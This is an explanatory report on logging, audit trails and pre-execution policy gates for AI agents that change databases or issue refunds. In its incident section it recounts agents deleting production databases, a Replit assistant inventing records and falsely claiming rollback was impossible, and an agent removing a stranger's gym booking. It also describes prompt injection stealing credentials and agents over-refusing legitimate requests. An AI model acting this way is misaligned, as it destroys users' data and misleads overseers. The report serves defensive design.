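# Traceability of AI actions that write to databases or trigger transactions: logging and controlled execution for agentic systems

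## How an AI agent changes a database or starts a transaction

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and other software carries them out. Businesses first used language models mainly to produce text for people to read, but agents also change customer records, issue refunds, place orders and alter server settings. Each of these is a side effect, a change outside the agent that remains after the loop ends. When a side effect is wrong, someone has to find out what caused it, on whose behalf the agent acted and what resulted, and then correct it. How hard this is depends largely on the software between the model and the systems it affects.

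### The agent loop and a refund of $480

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent. A customer writes that an espresso machine arrived broken and wants the $480 back. The agent looks up the order, marks it as refunded in the retailer's database, has the payment provider return the money and emails the customer. The lookup changes nothing, while the other three actions leave side effects. In all four cases the model produces only a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, which software then executes on an outside system:

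```json
{"name": "get_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-20417"}}

{"name": "update_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-20417", "status": "refunded"}}

{"name": "create_refund",
 "arguments": {"payment_intent": "pi_7Kx", "amount": 48000,
               "reason": "requested_by_customer"}}

{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "dana@example.com",
               "body": "We have refunded $480 to your card."}}
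```

The pairing of a name with arguments follows *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The refund call's arguments follow *Create a refund*, the payment company Stripe's instructions for programmers. Stripe counts money in the smallest unit of the currency, so $480 becomes 48000 cents.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, lays out the loop that produces such calls. Applied to the refund, it runs as follows:

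1. The application sends the model its context: the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and a description of each available tool, including the arguments it takes.
2. The model outputs a tool call, here `get_order`, and stops.
3. The application reads the name and arguments out of that output and runs the matching code, which queries the database.
4. The application adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model.
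5. The model outputs another tool call or a final answer. The application repeats the cycle for as long as tool calls keep coming.

The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same arrangement for the models it hosts. An action therefore always exists as data before it happens, which makes it easier to check or record. The retailer can't step in at that point for some tools, such as web search, because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. The application usually learns of these calls only after they are complete.

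The model also receives only the tool's description and the text the tool's code returns, not the code itself. If badly written code returns "refund succeeded" after the connection to Stripe has timed out, the model's next tool call may well send an email confirming the refund. One output can also contain several tool calls, and an application that runs them in parallel may send the email before the refund has failed.

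### Who holds the credentials, and who receives the request

Stripe accepts a refund request only with the retailer's secret key. The executor, the component that holds the credentials and carries out permitted tool calls, adds the key when it sends the request. The model does not need the key, so neither the tool call nor the model's context should contain it.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains what goes wrong without this separation. In an early version of the company's hosted agent service, code written by the model ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the credentials. A prompt injection, which is hostile text that steers a model that reads it, could therefore expose the credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment. In the redesigned service, a vault outside the container where this code runs stores the access tokens for custom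 tools. A proxy fetches the right token and makes the external call, and the software that runs the agent's loop never handles the token.

Keeping the key away from the model solves a security problem, but actions remain hard to attribute. The retailer's database receives an SQL statement from a database account (SQL is the language programs use to read and change most databases). Stripe receives a refund request with the retailer's key, and the mail service receives a message to deliver. None of them receives the customer's complaint or the other two requests. If the retailer's website, its clerks' software and its agent all share one key, Stripe cannot tell from the key which of them sent the refund request.

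Such sharing is easy to fall into because agents often work under machine accounts and API keys, as OWASP's threat guide *Agentic AI* (2025) notes. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also warns of the "confused deputy", an agent with more privileges than its user, which an attacker tricks into using them. The refund agent could become one, since its key may work for every charge the retailer has taken, while the customer in the chat has a claim on only one. Stripe lets the sender attach custom key-value pairs to a refund as metadata, so the executor can include a reference to the agent's task. The field is optional, so someone has to write the code that fills it.

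### Where a database transaction ends

In commerce a transaction is a purchase or a payment, but in database work it is a group of changes that all take effect together or not at all. The *Transactions* section of the manual for PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, gives the example of a bank moving $100 from Alice's account to Bob's. The transfer takes several updates, and a crash partway through must not debit Alice without crediting Bob. The programmer therefore puts the updates between the commands BEGIN and COMMIT. Other users of the database see none of the changes until COMMIT, and a failure or a ROLLBACK command before then cancels them all. Once committed, the changes survive even a crash moments later.

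The retailer can protect its own bookkeeping in the same way:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE order_id = 'A-20417';
INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount_cents) VALUES ('A-20417', 48000);
COMMIT;
```

The order can now never show as refunded without a matching row in the refunds table. But this guarantee covers only the database, and the payment and the email happen outside it. If the executor opens a transaction, changes the order row, calls Stripe and then crashes before COMMIT, the database rolls back the change. The order still shows as paid, even though Stripe has already returned the $480. If the executor instead commits first and the call to Stripe then fails, the database shows a refund that the customer never got. No ordering solves the problem for the email, because it can't be recalled once sent.

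Even inside the database, an agent's task does not automatically form one transaction. PostgreSQL treats each statement outside a BEGIN and COMMIT pair as a separate transaction, and the Model Context Protocol has no session that ties one tool call to the next. If the retailer had offered one tool for the order row and another for the refunds table, each would normally commit separately, and a crash between them would leave the order and refund records inconsistent. To join the updates, the tool server can open a transaction, return an identifier for it and accept that identifier in later calls, but this works only if the model copies the identifier correctly. Putting both updates inside one tool is simpler when the steps are known beforehand.

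Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, see this as a general defect of the software that runs agents, because it handles each tool call as an independent request and offers no commit or rollback for the task as a whole. They promise rollback only for local changes. They hold outside effects back until a check of the whole task has passed, because these effects may be impossible to undo once released.

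### Four records that people call "the log"

After a disputed refund, someone will ask for the logs. The retailer probably has several, and they serve different purposes.

| Record | Question it serves to answer | What it holds of the $480 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | What did the customer and the agent write to each other? | The complaint and the agent's replies |
| Developer's trace | What path did the request take through the software, and where did it slow down or fail? | A timed entry for each tool that ran |
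| Database's change log | Which changes must the database redo after a crash? | The change to the order row |
| Audit trail | Who or what did this, under whose authority, and what changed? | All three side effects, with any approval |

The transcript is the easiest record to read and also the easiest to overrate, because it contains the agent's sentence "We have refunded $480 to your card" whether or not Stripe paid. The model's context is not a safe substitute. In long tasks, the surrounding software often replaces older messages with a summary to save space, and Anthropic's engineers note that the originals are then recoverable only if something else has stored them. For that reason, their own service keeps a separate session log, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes as an append-only list of every model call, tool call and result, from which one can reconstruct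 a whole run. This log is much closer to an audit trail, but a tool result in it is still only what the tool reported about Stripe, which may differ from Stripe's own record.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines a trace in *Traces* as the path of a request through an application. For AI applications, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name of each tool and the identifier of each call, but makes arguments and results opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. If a retailer keeps these defaults, its trace will show that `create_refund` ran at 14:02 and took 300 milliseconds, but not that the amount was $480 or whose card received it. The defaults are sensible for finding slow software but close to useless for settling a dispute about money.

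The database keeps a change log for its own recovery. Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains that the database must write a description of each change to permanent storage before it alters the data files, so that after a crash it can redo any changes that had not reached them. The log is therefore a reliable record of changes to the order row. It covers nothing outside the database, and recovery does not require it to contain the customer's request or the name of an approver.

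An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions, decisions and approvals, kept so that others can later establish what happened. One definition from NIST, the American standards agency, calls for a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation "from inception to results". For the refund, that record must run from the customer's message to the money reaching the card, across three systems that operate independently. Such a record is not created by default. The 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol recommends that client applications log tool use for audit purposes, but does not require it.

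### What an agent adds to ordinary automation

Companies automated refunds long before language models existed, and refund scripts have the same gap between database and payment provider. But a programmer fixed the script's steps in advance, so someone who knows the input and the script's version can usually work out what it did, even from records with little detail.

That inference fails for agents. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) examines four established methods of recovering from software failures and argues that agents break the assumptions of each. Durable workflow systems, for example, save the result of every step and replay the results after a crash, but developers must define the sequence of steps, and an undo action for each, in advance. A model call generates an agent's next step at run time, and that step may be new code for which nobody has defined an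 undo action.

The same input can also lead to different actions. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) describes a small test in which two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, wrote SQL for six fully specified database changes, five times each. In 15 of the 60 trials, the models wrapped the change in a block that repeated the validity checks and raised an error on a violation; other answers attached a condition to the change itself. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) also reports substantial variance when agents repeated ten data tasks three times. How much of this variation reaches the database depends on the tools. The `update_order` tool uses SQL that the retailer's programmers wrote once and tested. A general tool such as `execute_sql` takes any query as its argument, so variation in the model's SQL reaches the database.

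Agents also start other agents. The support agent might give the refund to one sub-agent and the email to another, each with its own loop and context. Sun and Li's team observe that sub-agents working in parallel discover what they need as they go, so developers often cannot identify conflicts between them in advance. To reconstruct the task afterwards, an investigator needs all its records to share a value called a run identifier, which every sub-agent has to pass on.

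A script runs faster than any agent, but it repeats steps that people could review beforehand. An agent that misreads the returns policy can make that mistake with hundreds of customers overnight, in a slightly different way each time, before an employee opens the first complaint.

### Traceability and controlled execution

Traceability means being able to establish who or what caused each side effect, under whose authority, and what it changed. The agent usually acts under delegated authority, using a permission on behalf of a named person or organisation. Controlled execution means that a tool call runs only after software outside the model has checked it, that accidentally repeating the call does no further harm, and that the operator can undo its effect where possible. The software that makes this check is called the policy gate, and it allows, refuses or holds each proposed tool call.

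Neither logging nor controlled execution is enough on its own. A perfect record of $480 going to the wrong card does not recover the money. Without control, the record is also unlikely to stay complete, because an agent that can reach the database by a second route, such as a password left in a file, can change rows without the logging software recording it. Forcing every action through the executor closes that route and provides a place to record the actions.

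Control depends on records just as heavily. A policy gate that looks at a single refund request cannot detect that the same customer got a refund an hour ago. *Cordon* describes a subtler case, in which an agent investigating an outage reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each call looks reasonable alone, and only someone who can follow the key from the log through the summary into the message would see the leak. Chen and colleagues ran 45 multi-step tasks that contained violations of this general sort. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before the effect became final, while the team's own system, which tracks how each result derives from earlier ones, stopped all 45. The figures show how much a check can miss without the history, but not how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the team chose the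 tasks for their risks.

*LogAct* uses the same log for traceability and controlled execution. The agent's intended action goes into a durable log, separate checking components read it there and add their votes, and the executor acts only when the log also contains a decision to proceed. An investigator can later read the same entry that was approved before the action ran.

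## Is unrecorded action the main risk?

Unrecorded action is probably not the main risk of agentic AI in general, because some of the worst damage is done before anyone could read a log. It comes close to being the main risk when small errors repeat unnoticed. The question matters to a company that is about to let an agent issue refunds. Records and checks depend on each other, but the company has to build one of them first, and one argument for starting with records is that unrecorded action is the main risk.

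### The case for records first

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the person who asked usually reads it and can catch the mistake, but a wrong action by an agent may go unseen. Hunt (2026), in *The Hard Part of Agentic AI Is Authority, Not Accuracy*, gives the example of an agent updating records. The model gets a date wrong, and two steps later that date ends up in the WHERE clause of an SQL statement, which selects the rows to change. The statement is valid, so the database overwrites the wrong rows without an error, and the agent reports success. Nobody notices for six weeks. If the company keeps its backups for thirty days, the original values may be gone by then.

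The refund agent could also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it misreads the returns policy and refunds customers who have missed the deadline. Stripe accepts every request, and few customers complain about money they weren't owed. Without a record of the agent's reasons, the retailer can't check them against the policy and may never detect the error. If an accountant does notice a rise in refunds, she can't tell whether the agent or a clerk caused it, or which refunds to reverse. The programmers have to guess at a fix because they can't tell which sentence of the policy the model misread.

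Missing records also make other failures worse, because a stolen key or a badly written tool does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. OWASP therefore recommends logs in its threat guide for several other problems, including tool misuse, deceptive behaviour by agents and abuse of the protocols agents use to communicate.

*The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, is probably the closest thing to an explicit ranking of risks. It calls the missing audit trail "the real gap" in governing agents, because often no record of what happened exists. It cites an unnamed industry survey in which most organisations said they couldn't verify what their agents do across business systems. More than a third had already put agents to work in finance and accounting. The article is weak support for a ranking, since IDC's director of content marketing wrote it and it ends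 by promoting the firm's research. Figures from IDC's own research also weaken the case, because they show problems that a complete audit trail wouldn't fix: 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents, and 35% can't shut down a rogue one.

### Where the official lists put it

Version 1.1 of OWASP's threat guide (December 2025) describes 17 threats. T8 is "Repudiation and Untraceability" (to repudiate an action is to deny having taken it). It covers actions that nobody can trace or account for because the logging is insufficient or the agent's decisions are opaque. The threat numbers don't indicate rank. OWASP groups the threats by features of the agent, such as whether it chooses its own steps or relies on stored memory, and T8 is in the group about choosing steps.

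Three scenarios illustrate T8. In the first, an attacker manipulates a financial system's records so that unauthorised transactions appear incompletely or not at all. In the second, an attacker triggers a security agent's actions in ways that leave little trace, so investigators can't reconstruct the break-in. In the third, logging fails systematically at a regulated company without any attacker, and the company can't show that its agent followed the rules. The financial scenario limits the claim that unrecorded action is the main risk, because the missing record hides the fraud but the attacker still needs some other weakness to make the transactions.

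In the same month, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which has no entry for missing records. OWASP's announcement highlights the hijacking of an agent's behaviour, the misuse of tools and the abuse of identity and privilege. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and the identity company Auth0 between them list the other risks, which include poisoned memory, cascading failures and rogue agents. But according to HUMAN Security, a vendor of protection against automated traffic, the document presents observability, the ability to see what an agent is doing, as a first principle that comes before the individual risks. It gives the same status to "least agency", the rule that an agent should have no more autonomy than its task needs. If managing all ten risks depends on records, their absence from the ranking is weak evidence that they are unimportant.

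The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, give accountability a category of its own. In joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they sort the risks into five categories and offer a scenario for each:

| Category | What happens in the agencies' scenario |
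|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, and an attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs software patches obeys an insider's request to "clean up" the firewall logs as well |
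| Structure | Agents accept one another's false outputs until a small fault spreads through the whole system |
| Accountability | Several agents together approve payments or update records, the outcome is wrong, and nobody can tell which of them caused it |

Only the accountability scenario is mainly about records, and even there the logs exist. A planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent each make part of the decision, and the evidence is scattered across their logs, so the company struggles to explain the payment, assign responsibility or show that it complied with the law. More logging would not necessarily help. The agencies warn that long chains of reasoning produce very large logs with much repetition, and reviewers may have trouble finding anything meaningful in them.

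Two of the other scenarios suggest that control has to come before records. In the privilege scenario, the attacker acts under the procurement agent's trusted identity, so each payment is logged but looks legitimate, which delays detection. In the behaviour scenario, the agent has permission to delete the logs an investigator would need. The agencies don't rank their categories, but they say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

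### Permission, prompt injection and irreversibility

Hunt, chief technology officer of the cloud company Caylent, makes the fullest case that excess permission is the main risk. He thinks the hard problem is deciding what identity an agent may act under, what it can touch and who authorises each action. In his view, a better model makes wrong actions rarer but doesn't change what happens when one occurs. He worries less about a tool called `deleteEverything`, whose name is an obvious warning, than about `updateRecords` or `archiveUsers`, which sound harmless but can change thousands of rows. He also wants companies to be able to contain, detect and reverse a wrong action, and he asks for a log entry before any action that changes data.

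Prompt injection is the candidate for main risk with the widest reach. OWASP maps it to six of the ten categories in its agentic Top 10, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Injection works because a language model receives its instructions and any outside text as one stream, and developers have no reliable way to mark which parts are commands and which are only data. The researcher Simon Willison considers an agent especially exposed if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The refund agent does all three, since it looks up orders, reads what customers write and sends emails. The category count measures how many kinds of failure an injection can start, but not how often it does so or how much harm it causes.

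Excess permission and prompt injection make a harmful action more likely or larger. Irreversibility doesn't cause errors, but it determines whether people can repair the harm afterwards. These risks also combine easily. For example, hostile text in a customer's message might lead an agent with too much access to delete a table that has no backup, and a missing log might then hide the cause. Naming one of these as the main risk is partly arbitrary, so it is more useful to ask which missing safeguard would have changed the outcome of a real incident.

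### Three incidents

In July 2025 a coding assistant from Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live production database. Help Net Security recounts that the assistant had explicit instructions to change nothing. It also invented thousands of fictional records and falsely reported that a rollback was impossible. No attacker was involved. The account gives no details of what Replit's platform logged, so the case is poor evidence about logging. It is clearer evidence of a missing control, because read-only access would have enforced the instruction. Instead, the model received the instruction as text while the assistant's permissions still let it write to the live database.

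A log would not have stopped that deletion, but it could have limited the confusion that followed. A record taken from the database rather than the assistant could have distinguished invented rows from real ones. An independent list of restore points would have shown that the report about rollback was false. Someone who believed that report might have given up on recoverable data.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. Techzine reports that the agent ran into a problem with credentials and tried to solve it on its own. It found an access token and sent a single request to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, to delete a storage volume. That volume held the production database,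 and the backups were lost with it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the whole event took nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect cars.

This action was recorded. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's statement for Railway on the incident, reproduces the command that deleted the volume. Railway's software had authenticated the request and treated it like one from any deployment script. The hosting company Upsun quotes Railway's chief executive as saying, "If you (or your agent) authenticate, and call delete, we will honor that request". A fuller log might have included the agent's reasons, but it would not have prevented the deletion.

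Two other safeguards, a token with narrower access and a delay before deletion, would have changed the outcome. In a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest scope Railway offers, and concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. The request would have failed with a narrower token. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

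Accounts of the recovery differ. Techzine writes that the latest restore point was months old and that PocketOS could not fully recover later data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway recovered the database and the customer is running again "with all their data". Timing may explain the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes early exchanges in which Railway seemed unable to restore anything. Railway's chief executive later wrote that the data was back, "apparently in full" in the outlet's words. Upsun reports that he stepped in after about thirty hours. Better information might have shortened the wait. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, but the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

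The evidence for the gym-booking case of August 2026 is weaker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about it, but the notice relays a report that the Australian broadcaster ABC News had published the day before. The user, whom ABC News calls Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes considerable public scepticism about his story. By his account, he asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to book gym classes, and it reserved places months ahead, beyond the gym's limit. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the person in first place, which made him third, and could not put that person back when he asked.

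The agent reported the removal to Andrew, so there was a record in his chat, but the gym could not see it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, nothing in the published story suggests that anyone told the removed member. The gym's website displayed booking limits that the underlying software did not enforce. The software also never checked whether a cancellation came from the member who held the place, which would have prevented the removal. A log kept by the gym would not have prevented it, but staff could have used the log to see the old order of the list and put the member back in first place. It is unclear from the reports whether the gym kept such a log.

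In all three incidents a permission or a check was missing, and better records would mainly have shortened the aftermath. This is weaker evidence against the claim that unrecorded action is the main risk than it seems, because each incident became public only after someone noticed the damage. Hunt's overwritten rows are hypothetical, and real errors of that kind may never reach a newspaper. Larger collections share this bias because they also leave out errors that nobody detected. ReversingLabs reports that, for a 2026 Top 10, OWASP compared its experts' votes with 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

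### What a day's delay costs

A simple calculation gets around the lack of data on unnoticed errors, at the price of assuming the numbers. Suppose the retailer's agent issues 2,000 refunds of $40 a day and 1% of them are wrong. If the retailer can't get the money back, its loss depends on how long the error continues:

```text
loss = refunds per day × share wrong × amount × days until found

found after 1 day:     2,000 × 0.01 × $40 ×  1 =    $800
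found after 30 days:   2,000 × 0.01 × $40 × 30 = $24,000
```

Keeping a log does not by itself change any number in this formula. It shortens the delay only if a person or a program compares the entries with the returns policy, for example every evening. A log also makes the clean-up easier if it records the reason for each refund. After thirty days, 600 of the 60,000 refunds are wrong, and the retailer can use the recorded reasons to find those based on the misread rule.

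A check before execution can also reduce the loss from this kind of error, but it must stop nearly all the wrong refunds to do as well as a review after one day, which limits the loss to $800 with no check. If nobody looks at the refunds for thirty days, the check must stop about 97% of the wrong ones to match that figure. A check that stops 90% leaves a loss of $2,400. A misread policy is also hard for an automatic check to catch, because every refund is for a real order and a modest amount.

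When an agent deletes a database that has no backup, the loss does not depend on the delay. If the data is worth $24,000, the company loses $24,000 whether nine seconds or thirty days pass, however well it logged the deletion. The log may still help prevent another deletion by showing which token the agent used.

Many actions fall between these two cases because they can be undone only for a limited time. In Hunt's example, the backups last 30 days but discovery takes 42. A review on day 29 would have saved the original values, but by day 31 it might have been too late. Early detection is worth far more in such cases than the refund formula indicates.

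When an agent acts quickly, however, later review does less to limit losses. An agent can run many tool calls in parallel, and a single call to a bulk tool may change 10,000 rows. If the refund agent made all 600 wrong refunds within a minute, an evening review would find the full $24,000 already gone. Only a limit that applies before the money moves, such as a maximum number of refunds per hour, would keep the loss small.

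Logging with regular review therefore limits harm that builds up slowly or can still be reversed, such as small wrong refunds, an order row with the wrong status, a silent overwrite within the backup period, or a stolen key that an attacker uses for weeks. Only checking an action before execution, or withholding the permission from the agent, prevents immediate and irreversible harm, such as a deletion without a backup, an email that contains another customer's data, or a large payment to someone who then disappears.

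An action's category can change. Since Railway added its 48-hour delay, customers can cancel a deletion made through the API, provided a record shows them in time that it is pending.

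## Deciding which actions may run

Before a retailer can control its agent's actions, it needs a list of what the agent can do. For each tool, the list should give what the tool can change, the most damage it can do and whether anyone can undo the change. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls that damage the "maximum completed effect", defined as the most serious outcome an agent can cause before another independent decision, such as an approval, can stop it.

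### The refund agent's tools

| Tool | What it can change | Largest damage per call | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Nothing | The model sees any customer's order and address | Read-only |
| `update_order` | The status of any order | One order with a wrong status | Reversible, if the old status is on record |
| `create_refund` | The retailer's balance and a customer's card | The full price of any past payment | Reversible at a cost, because the customer must agree to pay again |
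| `send_email` | What an outsider knows | One customer's data in another's inbox | Irreversible |

A general tool such as `execute_sql` can fall into any of the four classes, so the retailer has to rate it by the worst statement its database account permits.

Read-only tools can still cause harm. OpenAI notes that a company can't always undo a disclosure, and it recommends reviewing tools in combination as well as individually. For example, `get_order` alone only shows an address to the model, but an agent that also has `send_email` can send that address to a stranger.

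Some irreversible actions can safely run without a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying actions by impact and likelihood as well as by reversibility. The retailer could replace `send_email` with a tool that takes only an order number, looks up the customer's address and fills in a fixed text. Sending the email would still be irreversible, but it could do little damage.

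The list also goes out of date. A connection to another service that only reads data today may gain a write action in its next update. OpenAI advises companies to keep the new action switched off until the responsible person has reviewed it.

### The policy gate and a rule for refunds

The policy gate sits between the model and the executor. It receives each tool call as typed data, so the amount arrives as a number and the payment as an identifier, and there is no sentence to interpret. It checks who is asking and for whom, the target, the amount and the environment (test or production). A call that it holds waits for a person's decision. A rule for refunds might look like this:

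```text
create_refund

refuse unless                                    source of the fact
  caller is the production support agent         agent's own credential
  customer in the chat owns the order            sign-in token, orders table
  order is at most 90 days old                   orders table
  amount + earlier refunds <= price paid         orders and refunds tables
hold if
  amount > 20000 cents
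otherwise allow
```

The gate takes only the payment identifier and the amount from the model's tool call and looks up the rest. The refund for the espresso machine meets all the conditions, but the gate holds it for approval because $480 is more than $200. Because the agent changes the order row first, the order would show as refunded while the money waits for approval. A second rule can prevent this by refusing that status until Stripe has confirmed the refund. The retailer can hold back the email in the same way until the rest of the task is complete.

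AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a similar commercial gate. Companies write its rules in Cedar, a permissions language. The gate refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. The gate also hides any tool that the rules would refuse in every case, so the model never tries to call it. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the retailer would have to build the hold separately.

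AWS's example permits refunds under $500 and forbids them more than 90 days after the order. It takes the customer's identity from a sign-in token, which the model can't alter. But the order date is one of the tool's inputs, which AWS notes come from the model. A gate that reads the date from the orders table instead does not depend on the model to supply it correctly.

Software applies rules literally, so small errors in them matter. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes limiting refunds to "$500 or less", but its sample rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. If the retailer copied that condition for its own tool, which counts in cents, the gate would refuse every refund of $5 or more.

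The retailer must also decide what happens when the gate fails. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person in uncertain cases. This is the better default for payments, even though it delays some legitimate refunds.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

The retailer could instead write the same refund rule into the model's instructions. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with Claude Sonnet 5, using requests designed to provoke a violation, such as a transfer above a limit. Without the policy, the agent carried out a forbidden call in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy in its prompt, the share fell to between 13% and 15%, but the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Ordinary customers would provoke fewer violations, but an error rate of this size is still hard to accept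 for payments.

Every violation in the test used a permitted tool, so a list of forbidden tools would have stopped none of them. Shang and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge each call against the policy. It let violations through in about 8% of the hostile episodes and wrongly blocked a call in 6% to 7% of the legitimate ones. Such a model is useful for policies that nobody has turned into code, but a $200 limit needs only a comparison of two numbers, which ordinary software gets right every time.

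*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a gate that applies exact rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Without the gate, 66.3% of the calls that changed data in the airline tasks broke the policy, as did 30.8% in the retail tasks. With the gate, the figures were 2.6% and 6.9%. The agent ran on a fairly small open-weight model, so a stronger one would probably break the policy less often even without a gate.

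The agent cannot see many of these errors. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that in 78% of failed airline tasks the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Their gate, which reads the current database state before each change, raised the share of tasks done correctly from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o mini and from 61.2% to 71.6% with the stronger GPT-5.2. It added little in retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of their own conditions. Yu's team did find a benefit in retail tasks, but they counted policy breaches, including missing customer confirmations, while Reddy's team counted correct results.

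Rules need testing too. One of the four rules that Reddy and colleagues used was right in only 5% of its refusals. Yu and colleagues had a model draft rules from the written policies, and one draft blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the customer had been identified. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts. The team also ran the finished rules over records of earlier conversations to find rules that would have refused legitimate work. A retailer with a good audit trail can test a new rule the same way on last month's refunds.

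### Limits that need no judgement

A mistake in the gate matters less if other systems enforce limits of their own. OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it restricts, which for the order row means the database. The retailer can give the agent's tools an account with only these rights:

```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, refunds TO refund_agent;
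GRANT UPDATE (status) ON orders TO refund_agent;
GRANT INSERT ON refunds TO refund_agent;
```

If a tool using this account tries to delete an order or change its price, PostgreSQL rejects the statement. This follows the principle of least privilege, that an account should have only the access its task requires. The account can still change the status of every order at once, so the executor must also limit how many rows an update can change. It runs the update inside a transaction, checks how many rows changed and rolls back if more than one did.

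The same principle applies to credentials. An agent that works in a test environment should have a key that works only there, unlike the token with account-wide access that PocketOS's agent found. OpenAI also recommends short-lived credentials, each valid for one task and one receiving system. A token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to someone who finds a copy the next day. But ending the agent's task does not necessarily cancel a token that another service already holds, so the retailer must be able to revoke it separately.

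Limits on single actions need to be paired with a limit on their total. With only the $200 limit, an agent could make 150 refunds of that size in an hour and pay out $30,000 without any approval. The retailer normally issues 2,000 refunds of $40 a day, or about $3,300 an hour if spread evenly. A total limit of $8,000 an hour would leave room for busy periods and still stop a runaway agent early.

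### Previews

A person can't sensibly approve a database change without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, approval prompts showed a command but not its effect. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

 The conclusion drawn in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) is that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

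A useful preview shows the exact statement and the number of rows it would change. Suppose an employee asks an agent to archive a dozen old test orders and the model gets the date wrong:

```text
UPDATE orders SET status = 'archived' WHERE ordered_on < '2026-11-01';

rows this would change: 18,204
```

The statement looks harmless, but the error is visible in the number of rows it would change. To get this number, the executor can run the update inside a transaction, count the rows and roll back. This briefly locks the rows, so a query that counts the matching rows may be better for large tables. A wrong date can also select a plausible number of wrong rows, as in Hunt's example, so the preview should include a few of the rows. Because the data may change before someone approves the update, the executor should count again when it runs the real update, and roll back if the number differs.

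The retailer can't test a card refund and then cancel it in this way, so it has to calculate the preview from its own records, such as the price paid, earlier refunds and the amount that would remain.

### What the reviewer sees and what the approval covers

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the display matters. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request looks wrong only to someone who knows what is in the file. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each display, made 960 decisions about requests like this, half of them unsafe:

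| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seems to help further, but the study was so small that this further gain could be due to chance. For the held refund, the screen could read: "Returns $480 of the $480 paid for order A-20417 to the card that paid. No earlier refunds. Customer reports that the machine arrived broken." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on the experience of software practitioners, also suggests that prompts show whether the action can be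 undone.

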